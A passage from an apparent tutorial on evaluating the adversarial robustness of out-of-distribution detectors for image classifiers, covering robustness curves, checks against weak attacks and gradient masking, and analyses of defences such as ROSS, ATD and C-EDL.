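PGD's step size or number of steps has to grow with $\epsilon$. Forty steps of 0.5/255 suit a limit of 8/255, but they can move a pixel by at most 20/255. If a tester kept these settings and started from the original image, raising the limit above 20/255 would change nothing, and the curve would flatten regardless of the detector. The rule $\alpha = 2.5\,\epsilon/N$ avoids this by scaling the step size $\alpha$ with $\epsilon$ for a given number of steps $N$.

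*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes a second curve that plots an attack's success against its strength, measured in steps or queries, rather than the size of the change. By that measure, a defence that fails after 100 steps is more resistant than one that fails after 10, even if both end at zero accuracy. The extra steps make more work for an attacker but don't change the worst case, so it is best to keep the two kinds of curve separate.

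### Why the worst-case curve cannot fall

If $\epsilon_1 < \epsilon_2$, the set $B(\epsilon_1)$ lies inside $B(\epsilon_2)$. Any perturbation that gets the shoe accepted at the smaller limit is still available at the larger one. With the images and threshold fixed, therefore,

$$\epsilon_1 < \epsilon_2 \;\Rightarrow\; C^*(\epsilon_1) \leq C^*(\epsilon_2).$$

A measured curve can fall as perturbation size grows because an attack at a larger size may not try the perturbations that worked at a smaller one. FGSM can overshoot, as in the one-pixel example. A single draw of noise at 30% almost never corrupts only 3% of an image's pixels, so it can miss a perturbation that works at 3%.

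The remedy is to carry successes forward image by image. Suppose FGSM attacks five images, A to E, at three sizes:

| $\epsilon$ | Images accepted | Measured coverage | Coverage with successes carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A, B | 40% | 40% |
| 0.2 | B, C, D | 60% | 80% |
| 0.3 | D | 20% | 80% |

At a limit of 0.3 the attacker may still use the perturbation of size 0.1 that worked on A, so 80% is the better estimate. Carrying forward the highest percentage instead would give only 60%, because it ignores which images got through. The uncorrected curve is worth publishing as well, since a fall shows that the attack missed perturbations that were available to it. (A detector that draws fresh random noise for each decision can also produce small dips by chance.)

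### ROSS at three attack strengths

ROSS, the smoothing method that Stoica and colleagues proposed in 2026, is a useful case because they tested it at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 in both directions of attack. It takes an existing OOD score, the base score, and makes it harder to manipulate:

1. Make 25 copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to each.
2. Compute the base score of every copy.
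3. Take the median score, $S_{\text{med}}$, and the median absolute deviation, $\sigma_{\text{med}}$, which is the median distance of the 25 scores from $S_{\text{med}}$.
4. Add a bonus for stability if the median is above $S_{95}$, the level that 95% of held-out ID images reach.

The final score is

$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(S_{95}, S_{\text{med}}) + \max(0,\, S_{\text{med}} - S_{95})\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\right),$$

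with $\lambda = 0.05$. Suppose $S_{95}$ is 0.90 and two inputs both have a median of 0.95. If the first has a deviation of 0.005, its bonus factor is 11 and its score is $0.90 + 0.05 \times 11 = 1.45$. If the second has a deviation of 0.05, the factor is 2 and the score is 1.00. An input with a median of 0.60 scores 0.60 however stable it is.

The median helps because a perturbation has to raise the scores of at least 13 of the 25 noisy copies, so one that works only on the exact image has little effect on the median. The bonus is based on the hypothesis that scores vary more under noise for OOD inputs than for ID inputs. Stoica and colleagues apply it only when the median is high, because some far-OOD images have low scores that are very stable.

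At a threshold of exactly $S_{95}$, the bonus changes no decisions, because the final score reaches $S_{95}$ only when the median does. A threshold with 95% ID coverage should be close to $S_{95}$. But on unattacked CIFAR-10 images, with GEN, a base score that measures a form of entropy, adding the bonus cut FPR95 from 53.79% to 45.77%. This suggests that the threshold was somewhat above $S_{95}$, perhaps because different ID images determined the two values. With fDBD, the boundary-distance score that PRO-fDBD builds on, the bonus did not lower FPR95, which was 40.11% with the median alone and 40.31% with full ROSS.

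The table shows CIFAR-10 results under score-raising PGD with 40 steps. Stoica and colleagues report FPR95, which here is adversarial coverage at 95% ID coverage. Each figure is a percentage averaged over six OOD data sets. EBO is the energy score, computed from the sum of the exponentials of the raw outputs.

| Detector | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | not reported | 92.59 | 99.27 | 99.99 |
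| fDBD | not reported | 78.99 | 96.00 | 99.64 |
| ROSS with softmax | 43.98 | 55.87 | 69.03 | 89.83 |
| ROSS with EBO | 45.95 | 59.94 | 79.87 | 93.67 |
| ROSS with GEN | 45.77 | 58.80 | 70.35 | 88.08 |
| ROSS with fDBD | 40.31 | 51.05 | 60.51 | 81.99 |

The softmax detector has almost completely failed by 2/255, so its three points show only the end of the curve. Tests at 0.5/255 and 1/255 would show where it failed. The share of OOD images that ROSS with fDBD accepts rises in nearly a straight line, by about five percentage points for each 1/255, and hasn't levelled off at 8/255. ROSS with fDBD is the best detector in the comparison at all three sizes, but at 8/255 it accepts about 82% of attacked OOD images. It accepts 40% without any attack, which a graph starting at 2/255 would omit.

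On CIFAR-100 the same detector accepted 72.10%, 77.52% and 86.30% of the attacked images at the three sizes. All these coverage figures for ROSS may be too low because the attack targeted only the base score.

### Detectors that resist only one direction

ODIN and PRO also perturb the input, but in a chosen direction. ODIN's perturbation raises the classifier's confidence, so an attack meant to raise the score may raise it by less. PRO's lowers confidence, so an attack meant to lower the score partly duplicates PRO's own perturbation.

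The table gives AUROC at 4/255, in percent, because FPR95 under a score-lowering attack isn't coverage at a frozen threshold.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, score-lowering | CIFAR-10, score-raising | CIFAR-100, score-lowering | CIFAR-100, score-raising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 48.73 | 25.06 | 32.40 | 21.83 |
| ODIN | 50.43 | 25.85 | 27.76 | 31.36 |
| fDBD | 58.89 | 43.52 | 32.94 | 30.40 |
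| PRO with fDBD | 72.38 | 47.59 | 38.82 | 28.38 |
| ROSS with fDBD | 74.34 | 74.58 | 57.13 | 58.48 |

PRO's results fit the explanation well. On CIFAR-10 it adds 13.5 points to fDBD against the score-lowering attack but only 4.1 against the score-raising one. The gap widens at 8/255, where the gains are 18.6 and 1.8 points. On CIFAR-100, PRO makes fDBD slightly worse against score-raising attacks at every size.

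The evidence for ODIN is mixed. On CIFAR-100, it does better against the score-raising attack than the score-lowering one at 4/255 and at 8/255, where the figures are 10.90% and 4.75%. The paper's text swaps ODIN's two figures for 4/255, which makes ODIN look weaker against the attack it should resist. On CIFAR-10, both ODIN and the softmax detector are much weaker against score-raising attacks at every size, so any protection ODIN's perturbation gives there is too small to change the overall pattern.

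ROSS has no preferred direction, and its results for the two attacks are within 1.4 points of each other in the table.

### Curves that cross

Adding more noise to the copies makes ROSS harder to attack but worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs when there is no attack. Stoica and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with GEN as the base score. With a noise level of 0.025, AUROC was 91.15% without an attack and 18.94% under the score-raising attack at 8/255. With a noise level of 0.25, AUROC was 58.84% without the attack and 50.46% under it. The second curve is much flatter mainly because AUROC was already low without an attack.

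Adversarial coverage at 95% ID coverage, in percent, makes the choice harder still. The lowest figure in each column is in bold.

| Noise level | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | **32.19** | 65.61 | 84.74 | 95.68 |
| 0.05 | 36.07 | **53.17** | 71.12 | 85.41 |
| 0.1 | 45.77 | 58.80 | **70.35** | 88.08 |
| 0.25 | 82.11 | 82.96 | 83.69 | **83.90** |

A different setting does best at each perturbation size, so someone reporting only one size could make any of the four look best by choosing which size to report. The noise level of 0.25 does best at 8/255 even though it accepts 82% of unattacked OOD images.

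The ranking of classifiers also depends on the perturbation sizes tested. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows that for any two sets of sizes with none in common, one classifier can be more robust than another at every size in the first set and less robust at every size in the second. When Scionis and colleagues changed the size used to rank published defences, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under L2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places under L-infinity.

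### When larger perturbations become easier or harder to detect

Two older experiments, both with attacked ID images that a detector was supposed to flag, produced curves that run in opposite directions.

In the master's thesis *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, Elflein (2021) studied a network that estimates the density of the training data around an input. Unfamiliar images should have a low density. Under L-infinity PGD on CIFAR-10, however, the estimated density rose as the attack grew stronger, and the attacked images became almost undetectable.

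This may be because the density is, up to a constant, the sum of the exponentials of the network's raw outputs, $\sum_k e^{z_k}$. An attack that pushes an image deep into a wrong class raises one of these outputs and therefore the density. In the three-digit example, raw outputs of 0, 1 and 2 for the shoe give a sum of 11.1, while 0, 1 and 7 give about 1,100.

The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent, for using the density to separate clean from attacked images. FGM is the single-step gradient attack, called FGSM when the L-infinity norm limits the perturbation.

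| Limit on the perturbation | FGM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 95.37 | 33.82 |
| L-infinity, 0.5 | 99.97 | 34.64 |
| L-infinity, 1.0 | 100.00 | 34.59 |
| L2, 0.3 | 64.29 | 65.30 |
| L2, 0.5 | 69.33 | 70.76 |
| L2, 1.0 | 70.31 | 51.61 |

With groups of equal size, a perfectly reversed ranking scores $1 - \ln 2$, or 30.7%, against about 50% for guessing. The L-infinity PGD results are close to that minimum, so nearly all the attacked images must have had a higher density than the clean ones. The single large step had the opposite effect, probably because it moved every pixel a long way without checking how the density changed along the way.

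The L2 results for PGD rise and then fall as the perturbations grow. Small perturbations may leave an image between two classes, where the density is low, while larger ones move it further into the wrong class. However, Elflein tested nothing between an L2 limit of 1.0 and an L-infinity limit of 0.3, which allows an L2 length of up to 16.6.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that the softmax score's AUROC for separating clean from attacked images was 37.0% at 2/255, 10.5% at 4/255 and 2.3% at 8/255, because PGD made the networks very confident in the wrong class. A Mahalanobis detector reached 88% at 8/255. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) describes adversarial examples as typically lying in low-density regions, but it found that clean and adversarial images have almost the same density under robust classifiers. It would be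 unwise to assume that a new detector follows any of these patterns without plotting its curve.

In the other experiment, large perturbations made attacked images easier to reject. Abbasi, Shui and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Metrics for Differentiating Out-of-Distribution Sets*, trained classifiers with an extra "reject" class on both ID and OOD images. They then generated 5,000 attacked images by running FGSM on a different network, and tested the classifiers on them. They counted an error when a classifier neither rejected an image nor labelled it correctly. As the perturbations grew, the error rate of an ordinary classifier rose, while that of the best classifier with a reject class fell towards zero.

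The classifiers' error rates depended on which OOD images they had trained on. For CIFAR-10, the best classifier had trained on images from CIFAR-100, which lie around all the ID classes in the network's internal features. Another classifier, trained on house numbers, which cover the classes poorly, made almost as many errors as the ordinary classifier. Abbasi and colleagues also measured the average distance from each attacked image's features to those of its four nearest training images. This distance grew with the perturbation, and once it reached the typical distance of the CIFAR-100 images, the best classifier began to reject the attacked images as OOD.

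An attacker who is allowed a large perturbation can still choose a smaller one that the classifier doesn't reject, so raising the limit doesn't make the attacker weaker. Where the measured error rate falls at large sizes, the worst-case error is therefore still at least as high as the curve's earlier peak. Counting each input that was successfully attacked at one size as an error at all larger sizes would show this.

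### Summarising a curve

An average over all sizes is convenient, but it can hide the size at which a detector breaks. Let $d_i$ be the smallest perturbation that gets image $i$ accepted, and $E$ the largest size on the graph. The average coverage from zero to $E$ is

$$\frac{1}{E}\int_0^E C(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\min(d_i, E)}{E}.$$

Suppose detector A accepts no OOD images at perturbation sizes below 4/255 and all of them at 4/255 and above. Detector B accepts half of them without any attack and the other half only at 8/255. Both have an average acceptance rate of 50% between zero and 8/255. But for an operator who expects perturbations of up to 2/255, A is better because it accepts no OOD images in that range, while B accepts half of them.

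The average also depends heavily on where the curve starts. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) argues that, for this reason, the area under a classifier's robustness curve isn't a fair way to compare models with different clean accuracy. Scionis and colleagues rank defences by how far each curve lies from the best result at every perturbation size. Their index doesn't require picking one $\epsilon$, but it still reduces the whole range to a single number, and that number depends on which other defences are compared.

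A better summary gives coverage with no attack, the breaking size, and coverage at the largest size where the images still make sense. The breaking size is the smallest perturbation at which coverage exceeds a limit the operator chose beforehand, such as 10%. Because a test includes only certain sizes, the breaking size is best reported as a range, such as "between 1/255 and 2/255". Even that range is only an upper estimate, because a stronger attack might succeed at a smaller size.

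With a limit of 10%, all four noise levels of ROSS have a breaking size of zero. With a limit of 50%, the noise level of 0.25 still fails at zero and the other three break between zero and 2/255, so the published sizes are too coarse to rank them. Joining the measured points with straight lines gives average coverages of 76.1%, 65.8%, 68.8% and 83.4%, in order of increasing noise. These averages favour the noise level of 0.05, but they don't show that it lets through more than half of the OOD images at the smallest attack tested.

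## Checking that the attack was strong enough

If an attack gets a detector to accept only 15% of OOD images, the detector may be robust, or the attack may have missed perturbations that would have worked. A tester can't tell which from this figure alone, because measured adversarial coverage is only a lower bound on the worst case.

Weak attacks have misled many researchers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference whose developers claimed they could withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradient masking: their gradients were useless to the attack, but harmful perturbations still existed. The paper's new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

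### Five checks

Most of these checks take little compute, and the first ones catch ordinary bugs. Athalye and colleagues list symptoms of gradient masking, and several of the checks adapt these symptoms to a detector's coverage.

1. **Compare with the unattacked images.** An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so coverage of OOD images under attack can't honestly be lower than coverage of the same images without it. A lower figure means that the attack returned worse images than it received. The usual causes are a reversed sign, a random start that the attack never recovered from, or code that returns the last image instead of the best one. Adding the original image to the candidates corrects the figure but doesn't make the attack any stronger, so it is worth finding the cause first.
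2. **Compare PGD with FGSM.** PGD should get at least as many images accepted. A few images that only FGSM gets through are normal. If FGSM does better overall, PGD is probably stuck at a local maximum, or its steps are too short.
3. **Add steps and restarts.** Doubling the steps and using five or ten starts should change coverage by a point or two at most. If coverage keeps climbing, the attack hadn't finished, and the reported figure depends on how much computation the tester could afford.
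4. **Remove the size limit.** Coverage should then be close to 100%, since the attacker could replace the shoe with a seven. If it stays well below that, the attack is faulty.
5. **Compare with random noise of the same length.** If noise gets an image accepted and PGD fails with the same L2 budget, the gradients are probably misleading PGD. The budgets have to match, because salt-and-pepper noise is often much longer than the perturbations PGD is allowed and could then honestly beat it. For each image where only the noise succeeds, the tester can measure the length of the noise and rerun PGD with that limit.

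*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports results for a classifier that passes checks of this kind. Its accuracy was 76.31% under one step of PGD and 43.65% under 20 steps. Accuracy was 59.17% on images made to attack another network, so the direct attack was stronger than the transferred one. As the perturbation limit rose from 8/255 to 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, accuracy fell from 43.65% to 10.70%, 0.49% and zero. The noise check was rather small. It used 100 random points for each image on which PGD had failed, and none succeeded, whereas Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more.

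Sabre, a published defence, failed the second check in its own evaluation because it was more accurate under 100 steps of PGD than under FGSM. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) showed that fixing one line of Sabre's code breaks the defence, and it lists other warning signs. Sabre's evaluation used several nearly identical attacks, so each added little to the others. It also reported about 30% accuracy for an older defence at a perturbation size where the known figure was above 90%. Reproducing a known result before testing anything new would have exposed that error.

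A detector can pass all five checks and still be weaker than it looks. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes four defences that showed no clear sign of masking, although earlier tests had overestimated their robustness. In these defences, one term of the loss dominated the gradient and led the attack in a poor direction. The same could happen with a detector whose score is the sum of two parts. If one part has a much steeper gradient, PGD will follow it even where the attack could gain more from the other part. It may help to attack each part separately and then continue from the resulting images against the full score.

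It is also useful to plant a weakness and see whether the attack finds it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes modifying a defence so that adversarial examples are certain to exist within the size limit, then running the same attack on it. If the attack finds none, its failure against the real defence is little evidence of robustness. For a detector, a tester could choose a random perturbation within the limit for each OOD image and retrain the last layer to accept the perturbed copy but reject the original.

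### Flat regions in the GOOD detectors

Even an attack with generous settings can stall, as happened with the GOOD detectors, published in 2020. Their training makes it possible to prove an upper limit on the classifier's confidence for every image within a given L-infinity distance of an OOD image (0.3 on MNIST). The detectors used this confidence as the OOD score.

For most of the OOD images tested on MNIST, the network's output was flat, so small changes to the pixels didn't change the score, and every entry of the gradient was exactly zero. PGD changes each pixel according to the sign of its gradient. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD leaves such an image unchanged no matter how many steps it runs.

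A one-pixel example shows which checks can detect this. Let the score be

$$s(\delta) = 5 + 10\max(0,\ \delta - 0.1),$$

with a threshold of 5.5 and a limit of 0.2. Brightening the pixel by 0.15 is enough to get the image accepted, but the slope at the original image is zero. FGSM and PGD both stay at a score of 5 if they start there. Coverage is no lower than without an attack, PGD does as well as FGSM, and more steps change nothing, so the attack passes the first two checks and half of the third. Removing the size limit exposes the problem, because the attack still goes nowhere. Random restarts help too. A quarter of the starts between −0.2 and 0.2 land above 0.1, where the gradient leads to the best perturbation, so five starts find it with probability $1 - 0.75^5 \approx 76\%$.

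On GOOD, random starts made matters worse. The researchers used Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with 500 steps and five restarts. A random perturbation of up to 0.3 often moved an MNIST image straight into a flat region. They therefore made three changes:

- They started some attacks within 0.01 of the original image.
- They started others from a high-contrast copy, setting pixels above 0.7 to white and darkening the rest by 0.3, or to black if they were already darker than that. From there they ran 200 steps, undoing any step that failed to raise the confidence and halving the step size.
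- They also started from the best images found against each of the other models, and kept the worst result for each image.

The third change mattered most for CEDA, another method in the comparison, which looked much more robust without the borrowed starting points.

A detector can have zero gradients and still be robust. GOOD's guarantees hold against any attack within the size limit, including ones that nobody has invented. The strictest MNIST version gave clothing images an average confidence of 10.8%, barely above the 10% minimum for ten classes, and no attack of size 0.3 could raise that average above 40.8%. For handwritten letters, the average was 27.1% and the guaranteed upper bound was 99.2%. The guarantee rules out a complete failure on clothing but almost nothing on letters, so a tester has to rely on attacks for letters.

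### Re-testing earlier defences

In 2022, Azizmalayeri and colleagues showed that earlier tests had greatly overestimated several defences built for OOD detection. They ran PGD end to end, following the gradient of the detector's own score through the whole network. They attacked the ID images, the OOD images, and then both, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

The table gives AUROC in percent, with CIFAR-10 as ID data. HAT is a form of adversarial training designed for classifiers. OSAD trains on attacked ID images and adds layers that remove noise. ATOM aims for robustness on OOD images only. ATD, Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own method, trains a network to distinguish real ID features from the features of OOD images and from artificial features made by a generator.

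| Defence | No attack | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 98.3 | 15.6 | 44.7 | 6.7 |
| ALOE, softmax score | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| OSAD, OpenMax score | 82.7 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 25.1 |
| HAT, OpenMax score | 82.1 | 61.3 | 64.8 | 41.5 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues identified three faults in earlier tests. The tests of OSAD attacked the classifier instead of the detector. Those of ALOE limited perturbations to only 1/255 on CIFAR-10. Others, including those of ATOM, did not perturb the ID images. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained the defences in their main comparison with perturbations of up to 8/255, so the larger attack size alone can't explain why ALOE did so badly.

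Their main finding, that almost all earlier methods did worse than guessing, refers to the last column. They acknowledge that attacking both ID and OOD images effectively doubles the attacker's budget. When they attacked only the OOD images, ALOE, OSAD and HAT stayed slightly or moderately above 50%. ATOM's 15.6% also needs careful interpretation, because ATOM was never meant to resist attacks on ID images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* argues that an attack outside a defence's stated limits can be informative but doesn't break the defence.

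The figures for ALOE, OSAD and HAT may still be too high because they come from attacks of only 10 steps. ATD also passed a transfer check. When only the OOD images were attacked, its AUROC was at least 91.4% on FGSM images made against seven other detectors, compared with 86.2% under direct PGD.

Every undefended detector in the same comparison fell below 50% when only the OOD images were attacked, and later tests of undefended detectors gave similar results. On CIFAR-10, Stoica and colleagues measured AUROCs between 3.24% and 5.62% for the softmax, energy, GEN and ODIN scores under score-raising PGD at 8/255. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested many common undefended detectors and found high FPR95 under attack for scores such as entropy and ODIN, though the Mahalanobis distance was more robust.

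### Designing an attack for the detector

Some detectors add random noise to the input or transform it before scoring. Standard PGD may fail against them for reasons an attacker could easily work around, so a fair test needs an adaptive attack, one designed for the complete system. Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence except the random numbers it draws for each input.

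Suppose the detector applies a random transformation $t$ and then computes the score. The gradient for one draw of $t$ may point in a poor direction for the next draw. Athalye and colleagues average over several draws at every step, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT):

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[s(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x s(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x s(t_j(x)).$$

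The number of draws can matter a lot. Suppose every entry of the true average gradient is 0.01 or −0.01, and a single draw adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Averaging $n$ draws divides this standard deviation by $\sqrt n$. The last column gives the expected gain from one signed step, as a share of the gain from using the true signs.

| Draws per step | Signs correct | Share of the best gain |
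|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 16% |
| 5 | 67% | 35% |
| 25 | 84% | 68% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% |

(Taking many steps also averages out some of the error, so PGD would suffer less than a single step does.)

Other transformations have no useful gradient even when they aren't random. For example, rounding each pixel to one of eight levels has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues run such a transformation normally when computing the score but treat it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is approximate, but often good enough for PGD if the attack takes more steps.

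The attack also has to target the detector's final decision. A detector may compute an intermediate score and then smooth it, combine it with others or apply a second test, and a perturbation that raises the intermediate score can fail at any of those stages. If the goal is an undetected misclassification, the attack has to fool the classifier as well.

*TriScore* (2026) shows how much the balance between these two goals matters. The TriScore detector checks, among other things, whether the network's output stays consistent when the image is transformed. The paper evaluates it using an attack with an adjustable weight on evading the detector, where zero means attacking only the classifier. The table gives the percentage of images that were both misclassified and accepted for two of the four networks tested, at a threshold that rejects 5% of clean ID images.

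| Weight on evading the detector | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.0 | 16.3 |
| 0.25 | 96.0 | 98.9 |
| 0.5 | 95.3 | 99.3 |
| 1 | 70.7 | 97.4 |
| 2 | 26.2 | 31.0 |
| 4 | 24.2 | 21.6 |

On Swin-T, the detector looks strong against an attack on the classifier alone but fails almost completely against the best adaptive attack. An adaptive attack with a weight of 4, however, succeeds on only about a fifth of the images, presumably because it prioritizes evading the detector so heavily that it often fails to change the label. Anyone who tried only that weight could have reported that the detector was robust to an adaptive attack. The paper concludes that TriScore is not robust to a detector-aware attack.

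### Did ROSS face a strong enough attack?

Stoica and colleagues' main results for ROSS use PGD on the base score, before ROSS takes the median over 25 noisy copies and adds its stability bonus. They therefore also ran an EOT attack on the full detector, with five samples and a perturbation limit of 4/255. The EOT attack was less effective than the attack on the base score, leaving AUROC about three points higher and FPR95 about seven points lower.

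They attribute this to the base score having precise gradients, while EOT relies on noisy estimates. They cite Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) for the claim that EOT has no advantage over ordinary PGD until the noise reaches a standard deviation of about 0.5, five times the level in ROSS. They also argue that smoothing doesn't mask gradients, because it only summarises how the score behaves around the image.

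The rival explanation is that the EOT attack was poorly optimised. It targeted the full ROSS score, yet the attack on the base score changed the full score more. The EOT attack must therefore have missed better perturbations that were available to it, much as PGD does when FGSM outperforms it. This is consistent with Stoica and colleagues' own explanation, noisy gradients, which can cause an attack to miss such perturbations. It is still unclear whether a better adaptive attack would change the full score more than the attack on the base score does. If it did, ROSS's adversarial coverage would be higher than the main results suggest.

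The attack may have been too weak. Stoica and colleagues don't report the number of steps or restarts, or which base score they used, and five samples are few. If the attack took the gradient of the median directly, each step would have followed only the copy in the middle, because small changes in the other copies' scores don't affect the median. The gradient of the average score would use every copy. The stability bonus could also interfere with the attack, because it divides by the spread of the scores, so its gradient can become very large when the copies nearly agree.

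Attacks on other randomised defences were stronger when they used more random samples. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that raising the number of EOT samples from 5 to 20 lowered a classifier's accuracy by about 19 points at perturbation limits between 4/255 and 8/255. At 8/255, the increase from 10 to 20 samples accounted for more than six of those points. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a defence that injected noise kept its accuracy at about 40% or more against attacks that used one draw of noise, but attacks that used many draws could reduce its accuracy to zero.

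By contrast, *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) found EOT no stronger than ordinary PGD against its own smoothing defence. That defence also held up against 1,000 steps and ten restarts. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), an EOT attack with 10 samples was mostly 5 to 10 points stronger than PGD on two data sets but weaker on a third. ROSS could plausibly resemble any of these defences, so the question needs an experiment on ROSS itself.

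The experiment that takes the least compute would start the adaptive attack from the images that the base-score attack found, and keep a new image only if its full ROSS score, averaged over many fresh draws of noise, was higher. Apart from chance variation, this attack can't do worse than the base-score attack. If it does no better even with many steps and 100 samples per step, Stoica and colleagues' explanation becomes much more convincing. If coverage rises substantially, the main results are too optimistic.

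A second experiment would keep the noise constant, using the same 25 patterns for the attack and the final decision. ROSS would then be deterministic, with no random error in its gradients. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) did this with three randomised defences for classifiers and found that the deterministic versions were similarly robust, which suggests that the defences' robustness didn't come from randomness.

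If ROSS did much worse with fixed noise, the original attack may have been too weak, or the attacker may have benefited from knowing the noise in advance, which a real attacker wouldn't know. Scoring the same attacked images again with fresh noise would help separate these explanations. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the effect of knowing the noise can be large. In its tests, EOT gradients had a correlation of only about 0.17 with the gradients for the noise used in the final decision. The gap is probably smaller for ROSS, because the median of 25 copies varies less than a single random output. A 100-copy version would vary even less, and Stoica and colleagues found that it was about as robust as the 25-copy version against the base-score attack.

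They also tried black-box attacks, which use only the detector's outputs, and report that these couldn't reliably change the ROSS score at limits up to 8/255. They don't name the attacks or give figures. PGD on the base score gets many more OOD images accepted within that limit, so the black-box attacks missed perturbations that exist. That failure gives no sign of gradient masking, but it is only weak evidence of robustness.

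The black-box attacks may have needed to repeat their queries. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) found that sending each image 5 or 10 times and averaging the outputs made attacks on randomised classifiers more effective, even when the total number of queries stayed the same. A convincing black-box test of ROSS would also average the outputs of repeated queries, and would report coverage against the number of queries.

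## A complete test with three attacks, step by step

Conflict-aware evidential deep learning (C-EDL) is the defence that cut adversarial coverage on clothing pictures from 52.21% to 15.51%. Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2025) tested it with PGD, FGSM and salt-and-pepper noise in their preprint, *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution*. The formulas and detailed tables come from that preprint. Barker and colleagues presented C-EDL at a conference in 2026, and their slides give the same main coverage figures for clothing.

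An ordinary evidential network (EDL below) processes each image once, so if a perturbation raises the evidence for that exact image, nothing corrects the mistake. C-EDL adds a check to a trained network without retraining it. It makes several copies of the image, slightly rotated, shifted or noisy, which should still show the same thing. If the network's evidence differs between copies, C-EDL reduces that evidence.

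### How C-EDL adjusts the evidence

For $T$ copies and $K$ classes, let $\alpha_k^{(t)}$ be the Dirichlet parameter for class $k$ on copy $t$. C-EDL measures two kinds of conflict. Conflict within a class is how much that class's parameter varies from copy to copy:

$$C_{\text{intra}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k},$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the parameter over the copies. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) Conflict between classes is high when a single copy supports several classes about equally:

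$$C_{\text{inter}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left(1 - \exp\Big(-\beta \sum_{k<j}\Big(\frac{2\,m_{kj}^2}{M_{kj}\,S^{(t)}}\Big)^2\Big)\right).$$

Here $m_{kj}$ and $M_{kj}$ are the smaller and larger of the two classes' parameters on copy $t$, and $S^{(t)}$ is the sum of all the parameters on that copy. C-EDL then combines the two measures, averages the parameters over the copies and scales the averages down:

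$$C = 1 - (1 - C_{\text{intra}})(1 - C_{\text{inter}}) - \lambda(C_{\text{intra}} - C_{\text{inter}})^2, \qquad \tilde\alpha_k = \bar\alpha_k\, e^{-\delta C}.$$

The main tests used five copies, with $\beta = 1.5$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$.

The perturbed shoe from the three-digit network has parameters (1, 2, 8). If a rotated copy gives (1, 6, 2) and we use only these two copies, the class averages are 1, 4 and 5 and the standard deviations are 0, 2 and 3. So $C_{\text{intra}} = (0 + 0.5 + 0.6)/3 = 0.37$. $C_{\text{inter}}$ is only 0.04, because in each copy one digit's parameter is much larger than the others. Together they give $C = 0.34$, which multiplies the averages by 0.71.

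The total evidence was 8 for the perturbed shoe alone. Averaging the copies lowers it to 7, and the conflict adjustment lowers it further to 4.1. With the threshold of 6 from the earlier example, the ordinary network and averaging alone both accept the shoe, while C-EDL abstains.

In an illustration from the preprint, a picture of a coat had a conflict score of 0.341, while the digits scored between 0.000 and 0.001. The defence depends on this difference. Each method in the test had its own threshold, so scaling every input's evidence by the same factor would not have changed any decisions.

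### Parameters below 1

The scaling can produce parameters that an evidential network never produces. Suppose the averages are (20, 1, 1) and $\delta C = 1$. The parameters become (7.36, 0.37, 0.37), and the uncertainty $K/S$ rises from $3/22 = 0.14$ to $3/8.09 = 0.37$, as intended. But an evidential network also gives each class a belief mass, $(\alpha_k - 1)/S$, which is its share of the total support. Two of these masses are now −0.08, and a negative belief mass is meaningless. For an input with no evidence, (1, 1, 1), the same scaling gives an uncertainty of 2.72, although it should not exceed 1.

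This could affect decisions as well as definitions. The main results use differential entropy to measure uncertainty, and for (20, 1, 1) the adjustment lowers it from −4.19 to −5.16. Lower entropy means a more concentrated distribution, so by this measure the adjusted input looks more familiar. A parameter below 1 concentrates the distribution where that class's probability is close to zero.

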